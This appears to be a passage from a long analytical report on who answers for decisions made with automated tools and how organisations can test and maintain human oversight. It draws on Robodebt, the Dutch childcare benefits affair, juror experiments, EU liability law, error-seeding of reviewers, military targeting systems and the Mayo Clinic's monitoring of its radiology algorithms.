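The reviewer knew from her training that payroll records sometimes belong to the wrong person. She could have opened the record, but logging in to the payroll system takes four minutes, half the time she had. She owed the applicant reasonable care, and she also had a duty to tell the office that the quota left no time for checking. Most of the blame for skipping the check moves to the manager if she told him this and he ignored it, but much of the blame stays with her if she had a quiet afternoon and still didn't check.

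Thompson recommends describing an outcome precisely before looking for the people responsible. In this case, different people are responsible for the single refusal and for the office's pattern of refusals. The ten reviewers examine 45 cases each a day, or 450 in total, of which about 421 are sound. If the shorter reviews raise the share of sound cases wrongly refused from 5% to 10%, wrongful refusals rise from 21 a day to 42. Each reviewer accounts for only about two of the extra 21, but the manager's quota accounts for all of them. Disciplining the reviewer who refused this applicant would leave the quota in place.

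### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Official inquiries into two national scandals traced responsibility in a similar way. In both cases, public bodies acted on automated analysis of people's benefits, though neither case involved a set of modern AI tools.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply payslips, the government often spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she spent unemployed. The government then demanded repayment of benefits.

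The scheme largely removed human review. Compliance officers used to investigate such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves through an online system, and the government issued many demands that no officer had checked.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned about income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, later told her superiors that debts were wrong. The commission criticised former ministers, including Scott Morrison, and senior officials, including Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme. Morrison rejected the findings against him. A separate investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken the public service's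 code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people the commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

A federal court found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The government cancelled the debts and used public funds to refund what it had collected and pay compensation. A royal commission blamed individuals for the scheme, but they bore little of the cost.

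The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could have to repay a whole year's benefit. *Ongekend onrecht* (*Unprecedented Injustice*), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, found that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the election. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority or its officials.

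From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and send those with high scores to staff for review. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these reviewers received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the model. However, the model was only part of the problem, because many of the best-known cases began when fraud investigators suspected whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the agencies' customers as a group. Even a reviewer who understood a family's situation had little room to help while the tax authority and the courts held that a small error meant repaying everything.

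In both countries, someone inside the government identified the problem long before the practice stopped. A Dutch legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a 2017 memo that the tax authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Putting more reviewers on the files would have done little about this, because nobody who received the warnings combined a duty to reply with the power and willingness to stop the practice.

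### An assignment made before the system runs

Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must oversee how an organisation works and, when they find a fault, correct it or recommend changes. He calls this prospective design responsibility. If they fail in this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster. The overseers need to be independent enough to resist pressure and knowledgeable enough to recognise a fault. These requirements conflict because people usually learn how an organisation works by depending on colleagues inside it. Thompson admits that his solution increases the number of people involved, though the added people have more precisely defined duties.

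The invented office could assign responsibility as follows before it processes any applications.

| Who | What they answer for | Power they need | What they must be able to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person at each vendor | What the tool compares, its known faults and every update | To correct or withdraw the tool | Test results and a current list of faults |
| Official who sets thresholds | How many entitled people each tool flags | To change a threshold or switch off a flag | A test on past applications for every change |
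| Manager of the reviewers | Time per case, quotas and the default for unexamined cases | To suspend a quota and limit the number of cases | Workload compared with available time |
| Reviewer | A careful decision on the evidence available, and reports of faults | To reject any flag, open any record and hold a case | Reasons for each refusal |
| Design owner | How the tools, rules and people work together | To suspend any tool, rule or quota | A written reply to every warning |

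The design owner fills the role of Thompson's overseer. In the traced refusal, the vendor did not know about the quota, the manager did not know about the matching rule, and the official did not know how her new threshold affected the queue. Only someone whose job covers the quota, the rule and the threshold is likely to see how they combine. This person should report to someone other than the manager whose quotas they may have to suspend. They should also have to answer each warning within a fixed period, such as ten working days, and explain any decision to continue.

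An assignment can itself create a crumple zone if it gives a junior employee a duty without the power to carry it out. The office can check for this by asking each named person what they would have done about the traced refusal, and when. If the reviewer says she would have needed the manager's permission to open the payroll record, the table is wrong and the manager should answer for the unopened record.

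The head of the office should still answer to the applicant, who shouldn't have to work out which of five people made the mistake. The office should pay first, then recover what it can from a vendor under the contract.

Some organisations prefer reviews that blame nobody, hoping that staff will speak more openly. Thompson discusses the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the choice but argues that an analysis which leaves out individual responsibility gives decision-makers inadequate guidance. An office can get much of the benefit of both approaches by protecting people who report mistakes promptly and recording who had the power to prevent those mistakes.

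### What jurors think of rejecting an AI's advice

A reviewer's legal position in court may depend on whether she agreed with the tool. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues that tested this. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found and whether the jurors learned its error rates.

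In a lawsuit over a bleed that a radiologist had missed, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Nearly 75% did when an AI had found the bleed, and 50% did when the AI had missed it too. That 50% fell to a third among jurors who learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

A radiologist's workflow also affects how jurors assign blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which a radiologist rejected an AI's correct flag on a brain scan. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) faulted the radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The study can't separate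 the effect of judging first from the effect of looking twice.

Judging first did not make participants more accurate in the heart-sound trial, so a procedure can apparently reduce the reviewer's legal risk without making patients safer. A hospital should therefore not treat lower legal risk as evidence that its review works.

Jurors also seem to consider what the AI recommended, not only whether the doctor followed it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave an invented cancer case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always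 harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting it at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74, while the German doctors rated them at 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. This may be because a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, while a doctor given unusual advice can follow only one of the two.

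These experiments used short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors, so they can't predict verdicts. They also didn't test benefits decisions. But they suggest that staff have a reason to agree with a tool even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues that this incentive pushes radiologists towards agreement and leads to unnecessary tests for patients. A benefits reviewer who followed the same incentive would refuse people who are entitled to benefits, because 14 of every 15 flagged applications in the invented office are sound. The office could counter this by stating in its policy, and on every file, how often flags are wrong.

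### The EU's new product liability rules

Jurors in those cases had to judge whether a doctor was careless. Product liability depends instead on whether the product was defective, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. Its preamble, published in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), counts AI providers as manufacturers and includes software delivered as an online service.

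Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, so a tool an office already uses doesn't fall under it merely because the date has passed. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into law, and five countries had made no known public progress. The national laws will differ. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that Germany's draft lets manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product, while Finland's does not.

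The directive matters far more to a hospital than to a benefits office. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself, so an applicant wrongly refused a month's benefit has no claim against the vendor under the directive. If the refusal made her ill, she could in principle have one, but it would be hard to show that a defect in the tool caused the illness. She may have claims against the office under other laws.

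Suppose a defect causes a hospital's tool to miss a brain haemorrhage, and the radiologist misses it too. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error, and a contract with the hospital can't limit the patient's claim. The manufacturer therefore loses one legal advantage of having a person who can be blamed when the system fails. The radiologist and the hospital may still be liable under national negligence rules.

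An organisation can count as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a tool outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that retrains a vendor's tool on its own scans should therefore take legal advice before using it.

The directive also makes it risky for a manufacturer to keep poor records. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can make a similar presumption when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption, but it would need evidence.

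### A record of each decision

Suppose the office discovers the payroll mix-up in April and corrects the record, and the refused applicant's appeal is heard in June. If an investigator then reruns the income tool, it will raise no flag. Unless the office kept a copy of the earlier data, the reviewer will seem to have refused the application for no reason.

Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, claims that most US health insurers can show that someone looked at a past decision, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. She gives no figures, and the article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The distinction is still sound, because an investigator can't reconstruct a decision without knowing the state of the whole system when it was made. On some accounts, a system is under human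 control only if its decisions can be traced in this way.

For the traced refusal, the invented office's record would look like this.

| What to keep | Entry for this refusal | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the tools, thresholds and rules | Income tool 4.2; flags differences above 200 | Whether a later change altered the result |
| Inputs as they were that day | Copy of the payroll record, matched on name and postcode | Whether the data or the tool was wrong |
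| Outputs as the screen showed them | Income flag visible; matching details hidden in a menu | What the reviewer could have noticed |
| Records opened and time spent | Payroll record not opened; seven minutes | Whether anyone examined the evidence |
| Decision and reasons | Refused for undeclared income of 6,000 a month | What the reviewer relied on |
| Working conditions | Quota of 45; 660 cases waiting | Whether the reviewer had time to do more |

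Many logs would omit the last row, because working conditions are not part of the application. Without it, the record shows that the reviewer did not open the file, but not that a quota discouraged her from opening it. The office should also keep warnings from staff and the design owner's replies, which show who knew about a fault and when.

Recorded review time is an imperfect measure of how carefully someone examined a case. Seven minutes with a file open may include a telephone call, and an experienced reviewer can settle a simple case quickly. But an average of a few seconds across thousands of cases, as in the Cigna documents, is strong evidence that nobody examined the cases. If managers use review times to punish individuals, staff will learn to leave files open while they do something else.

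Written reasons also take time. If each of the 300 daily reviews took an extra minute, the same 3,600 minutes would cover only 277 cases. The office could ask for full written reasons only when a reviewer refuses an application, and let reviewers choose from a short list when they approve one. Many systems instead require an explanation only when a reviewer overrides the tool. This adds to the pressure to agree with the tool and leaves the decisions most likely to harm people with the least documentation.

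The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*). They must generally keep them for at least six months, which is too short for many disputes. Product liability claims can arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and under Robodebt, people were asked about wages they had earned years earlier. The office should keep each record for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decision, restrict who can read the record, and add corrections as new entries so that nobody can overwrite the original.

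## Testing whether people are in control

Control over the tools depends on whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the facts had been different. An office has to test for this, because a complete record of a refusal shows only what the tools reported and what the reviewer did. Before testing, the office needs to know what control requires.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that being in the loop, even with the ability to intervene, is not enough if the person misjudges what the system can do.

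They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the decision-making system (people and rules as well as software) responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For an applicant whom the office suspects of hiding income, the test has two halves:

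- If she had no undeclared income, the office would not refuse her.
- If she did have undeclared income, the office would refuse her.

A system can get many cases right and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Similarly, a benefits tool that had learned to flag seasonal workers could look accurate on last year's cases, but it would fail the first half of the test for every seasonal worker who declared her income correctly.

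The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets both requirements, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The traced refusal involved a similar split, since the vendor's engineers knew that the tool matched people by name and postcode, but the manager who answered for the reviews did not.

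A person can be responsible for what a system does without being present when it acts. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink before driving, and a manager can likewise be responsible for a refusal he never saw if he set a quota that left no time to check it.

### Four conditions for the person who oversees

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask a narrower question, which is when a person overseeing a system is effective at reducing its risks. They give four conditions:

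- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks and has no conflicting aim that gets in the way.

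The first three together make someone morally responsible, on their account, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

The reviewer in the traced refusal could reject any flag, so she had causal power over that one decision, but not over the tool. She had eight minutes for the case and the login took four minutes, so she had poor access to the facts. The quota also gave her a reason to finish quickly, which conflicted with her duty to the applicant. Better training would have done little about either problem.

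Overseers can seem to have causal power when they don't. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that makes no relevant difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. The EDPS gives a real example from 2020, when the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

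Sterz and colleagues find versions of most of their conditions in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They point out that the article's list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting a system's output but does not mention the system's input. In the traced refusal, the output followed correctly from the input, which was another woman's payroll record.

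### Where the two accounts disagree

Suppose a reviewer in the invented office dislikes foreigners and upholds every flag against them. Sterz and colleagues would consider her oversight ineffective, however much power and knowledge she has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, so if the manager knows what the reviewer is doing and wants it, the office has control and the manager is culpable.

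The accounts also differ over approvals that the tools issue without a reviewer. No overseer examines those applications, so nobody meets the four conditions when the decision is made. The approvals could still satisfy tracking and tracing if they respond well enough to the facts and the design owner understands the tools and answers for the results.

An office therefore needs both accounts, one to judge its reviewers and the other to judge the whole arrangement. Even ten excellent reviewers would not catch the two or three unsound claims a day that no tool flags. Neither account includes a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough, so the office has to set its own standard before it sees the results.

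### Turning the conditions into measurements

Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human overseers only where evidence proves that they prevent harm in the specific case. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require such evidence. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of the algorithm. The invented office could test each condition as follows.

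| What control requires | A test the office can run | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Give reviewers flags that the office knows to be right or wrong | They treat both kinds alike |
| Tracing | Pick ten past refusals and ask the named people to explain them | Those who understand the tool and those who answer for it are different people |
| Causal power | Hold a drill in which a reviewer reports a faulty tool, and time how long its flags continue | The flags continue for days |
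| Epistemic access | Compare time spent on a case with the time needed to open its records | Refusals that took less time than the login |
| Self-control | Compare catch rates early and late in the shift | A marked fall in the afternoon |
| Fitting intentions | Compare decisions before and after a change in quotas or paperwork | Decisions change although the cases are similar |

The office can also ask reviewers whether they could have changed the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Asking reviewers is an easy way to get an early warning, but they may feel in control when they are not.

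### Why the agreement rate misleads

Many organisations would start with the agreement rate, because the software can count it automatically. In the invented office, 300 reviewed cases contain about 20 unsound applications and 280 sound ones. A reviewer who upholds 95% of the flags refuses 285 people, of whom at least about 265 are entitled to the benefit. The reviewer has rejected only 15 flags, so the catch rate on false flags cannot be higher than about 5%.

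The general relation is

agreement rate = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − k)

where p is the share of flags that are right, c is the share of right flags that reviewers uphold, and k is the catch rate on false flags. Even an office that knows p cannot work out both c and k from one agreement rate. The table shows how little the rate reveals, using 300 of the office's flagged cases.

| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Unsound claims refused (of about 20) | Entitled people refused (of about 280) |
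|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds 95% of flags without looking | 95% | 19 | 266 |
| Upholds 75% of right flags and 5% of false ones | 10% | 15 | 14 |
| Upholds 10% of flags without looking | 10% | 2 | 28 |
| Rejects every flag | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who rejects a tenth of the flags after careful review has the same agreement rate as one who rejects a tenth at random. A manager who set a target for disagreement to encourage independence could get either. The rate is no more informative when tools are usually right. If 95% of flags are correct, a perfect reviewer agrees with 95% of them, and so does someone who rejects one in twenty at random.

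### Seeding known errors

To measure the catch rate directly, an office needs cases where it knows the tool is wrong. It can create them by mixing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, into the ordinary work. Airports test security screeners this way. Their X-ray software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it.

The invented office could take 60 past applications that investigators have confirmed as sound and attach a false flag to each. Some would include another person's payroll record, others a misread payslip or back pay that looks like salary. Reviewing three of these a day for 20 working days would take 36 minutes a day, or 1% of review capacity. If reviewers rejected 45 of the flags and upheld 15, the catch rate would be 45 out of 60, or 75%.

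With only 60 seeds, chance could shift that figure considerably. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60), or about 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 64% to 86%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives about 63% to 84%. If ordinary false flags were as hard to catch as the seeded ones, the Wilson range implies that reviewers would wrongly refuse between 45 and 104 of the 280 entitled people they review each day. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 290 seeds.

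By the same arithmetic, a month's results are too few to rank individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see six seeds, and the interval for someone who caught three would run from about 19% to 81%.

The 75% applies only to the kinds of error that the office seeded. The office earlier assumed that reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of sound flagged cases, which means they catch 95% of false flags overall. Both figures can be true if most false flags are easy to dismiss and the office chose difficult ones for the test. The office should therefore report separate rates for mismatched records, misread documents and other types of error, and say how common each type is in real work.

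Seeding only false flags also gives a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects every flag. The office should therefore add confirmed unsound applications with correct flags. If reviewers uphold the flags on 45 of 60 such applications, they accept 75% of the correct flags and 25% of the seeded false ones, so their decisions respond to the facts, though imperfectly. The two kinds of seed correspond to the two halves of the tracking test. A third kind, an unsound application with the relevant flag removed, would show whether reviewers notice problems that no tool reports.

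Seeding will probably make reviewers look better than they are. People who know a test is under way tend to pay more attention, and they may recognise a seed from an old date or an odd file number. Seeding also can't test for faults that nobody has thought of. In the heart-sound trial, where the researchers in effect seeded every case in the last block, most participants never noticed that the system had failed.

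### Seeding live cases

An office could get more realistic seeds by adding false flags to pending applications, but this would put real applicants at risk. If reviewers upheld 15 of 60 false flags, the office would have to stop refusal letters to 15 entitled people before they went out. Even if it did, those people could get their money late.

Testing people on copies of closed cases avoids most of the risks of using live ones, provided an office removes identifying details and keeps the copies out of the payment system. A hospital can use past scans with confirmed diagnoses and a marker that stops the report from reaching a patient's file. If an organisation can't make a realistic copy, it should run the test in a training session and accept a less realistic result. Changing the tool's output on a live scan to test a radiologist would be very hard to defend.

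Seeding also affects the staff, who must be deceived to some degree because a reviewer who knows which cases are seeds isn't being tested. The office can tell everyone in advance that it seeds cases, explain why, and reveal each seed soon after the decision so that reviewers learn from it. It should use the results to fix screens, quotas and training before it uses them against anyone. Reviewers who fear punishment for upholding a seed will probably start rejecting flags they would otherwise accept.

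Even harmless seeds take time to review. If the office plants three a day, three real applicants wait longer so that it can find out whether its reviews work. That delay seems justified for a system that decides whether people can pay their rent, but the office should count the seeds in its workload.

### Time per case and reversals on appeal

If reviews average only a second or two, as in the Cigna documents, reviewers are not in control, but a longer average doesn't prove that they are. Reviewers who spend two minutes on half their cases and 22 minutes on the other half still average the intended 12. A better measure for the invented office is the share of income refusals that reviewers finish in under four minutes, because they could not have opened the payroll record in that time.

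Reversals on appeal show that particular decisions were wrong, and often why. They say much less about how many were wrong, because

successful appeals = wrongful refusals × share who appeal × share who win

If 18 people win their appeals in a month, the office made 300 wrongful refusals, assuming 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 60% of those win. If only 5% appeal, it made 600. To find out which figure is closer, the office has to reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

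### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

A biased tool can also strongly influence decisions when agreement is low, as an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and then decide how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. These people became the applicants for jobs and loans.

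The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform or repay well. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models had no access to either characteristic. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. No AI was given to 460 of the professionals, while 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Those with a model saw its grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic contributed to that grade. The researchers also told them whether relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

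Even when the model clearly favored one applicant in a pair, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. A manager looking at the 55% agreement rate would conclude that the staff were making their own decisions.

But the models did change who the professionals chose. Without AI, their choices favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With a generic model, the choices disadvantaged both women and Italians. Even after being warned about a biased model and rejecting nearly half of its advice, people still discriminated in the direction it favoured.

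Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the low agreement, but it isn't reassuring, because the generic models' bias still affected the professionals' choices. The professionals' own preferences also affected these choices, by about the same amount with either model as without one.

The experiment shows why a catch rate is hard to measure. The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' own checks (about 91% to 92%, against 84.5%), and most participants would have earned more by following whichever model they had. A recommendation could therefore be right about performance but wrong about fairness. An office has to decide which kind of mistake counts as an error before it can measure how many its reviewers catch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition depends on the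 same choice, since someone must decide whose reasons the system should follow.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The stakes in the experiment were only a few euros, and the applicants appeared only as rows in a table, so the percentages may not apply to real hiring. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of people and AI together and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. For the invented office, that would mean comparing wrongful refusals by gender and nationality before and after review.

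### Selecting military targets: Lavender

Military targeting is the hardest case, because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike and outsiders rarely see the records. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli army system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at its peak had marked about 37,000. They said another tool, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his family home, where the army often bombed him. By their account, an officer approved the strike.

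According to the sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Confirming that a target was male could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not two errors that the sources described, in which a man shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

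The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

These accounts contradict each other about what the software did. Their descriptions of the review are easier to reconcile, because an army can require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. A rule is weak evidence that people follow it, and testimony from six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit worked. Logged review times and a fresh examination of a random sample of targets could settle much of the dispute, but outsiders have neither.

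If the officers are right, their review was close to nominal, but someone may still have been in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. They conclude that the attack is under human control and that the commander is culpable. Commanders who knew about a 10% error rate and accepted it would be in a similar position, and saying that a machine chose the targets could understate their responsibility.

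### Selecting military targets: Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and helps staff match them with weapons. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that an army corps using it in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work comparable to what some 2,000 people did in the 2003 Iraq war.

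Maven's role has since grown. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. *The Washington Post* reported the same month that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, had suggested hundreds of targets for US strikes on Iran and ranked them by importance.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot, and that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The main argument that people remain in control is that officers choose the targets under established procedures, with legal advice, and a tool that shortens the search could leave them more time for judgement. Roorda, a scholar, argues that even a weapon that attacks without a human operator can be under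 sufficient control if commanders followed a proper targeting procedure before deploying it.

Critics reply that a person's final decision means little if they see only what the tools have selected and have no time to check the underlying information. The staffing figures partly support this. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 once did, each handles about 100 times as many, so the time the software saves may be going into producing more targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that procedures alone are enough, because telling commanders to assess a weapon doesn't ensure that they can do it properly. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether an enemy could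 tamper with it.

The pace of the Iran campaign does not show whether people were in control. The US military said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. But planners had prepared many of those targets beforehand and many teams worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Cooper said that a person comes at the end of the process, but did not say how many wrong targets that person catches.

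A person giving final approval can miss an error in the underlying data. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary US inquiry blamed outdated data that still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. The report did not attribute the mistake to AI, but an officer who saw accurate coordinates and a confident label would have had as little reason for doubt as the benefits reviewer who had another woman's payroll record.

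An army can seed errors into exercises, though not into real strikes. It could add outdated building records and men who share a militant's name to the target lists, then count how many of these errors its staff remove while working at wartime speed.

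## Keeping tools and reviewers in working order

An office that tests its tools and reviewers in January can't assume the results still hold in December. Forms, scanners and applicants change, vendors update their software, and reviewers get out of practice at work the tools now do for them. Many of these changes produce no error message.

### The Mayo Clinic's checks

Few organisations have published how they look after AI tools in daily use. One exception is the radiology department of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the 17 algorithms that the department's own staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began releasing them in 2019 but started systematic monitoring only in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

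One tool, which measures body composition on CT scans, accounts for 8,158 of about 10,400 weekly runs, while three others each run only three or four times a week. A system-wide total would hide almost anything that happened to the rarely used tools, so the team also tracks each tool separately.

Every day, software emails IT staff if a tool crashes or uses too much memory, and users report wrong outputs through a ticket system. The tickets matter because a tool that runs normally but outlines the wrong part of an organ sets off no alarm. Every week, the team checks how often each tool ran, how often it failed and whether its inputs have changed. The team also gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or when a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

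Once a year, the team reviews each tool in depth, comparing the scans it worked on with those it failed on and asking users what they think. In 2024, users of a tool that aligns PET scans with CT or MRI scans said that it saved a lot of time but didn't work with enough radiotracers (the substances that show up on a PET scan). The team says it would not otherwise have known what to improve next.

### How a control chart works

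The team uses control charts for the weekly check. A control chart plots a count over time, with a line at its usual average and limits above and below, commonly set three standard deviations from the average. A point outside the limits is unlikely to be due to chance, so someone looks for a cause. If cases arrive independently, the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of its average.

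Suppose the income tool in the invented office flags 64 applications on an average day, with a standard deviation of 8, so the chart's daily limits are 40 and 88. If the payroll link breaks and the tool flags nobody, the chart shows it the same day. If the tool slowly starts to flag 10% more people, the daily count rises to about 70, still well within the limits. Over 20 working days, the expected total is 1,280 and the limits are about 1,173 and 1,387, so a 10% rise, to 1,408, falls outside them. The office therefore needs monthly counts to find gradual change, as well as daily counts to find breakdowns quickly.

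Weekends and deadlines make real counts vary more than this formula predicts, so an office should set its limits from its own past counts. The Mayo team bases its limits for counts on data from previous years. That allows for growth in the number of scans, but a decline spread over several years could gradually come to look normal.

Control charts work poorly for tools that people rarely use. A tool that averages three runs a week will have no runs in about one week in 20 by chance, so one empty week is weak evidence of a fault, though four in a row would be convincing.

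### What the team found

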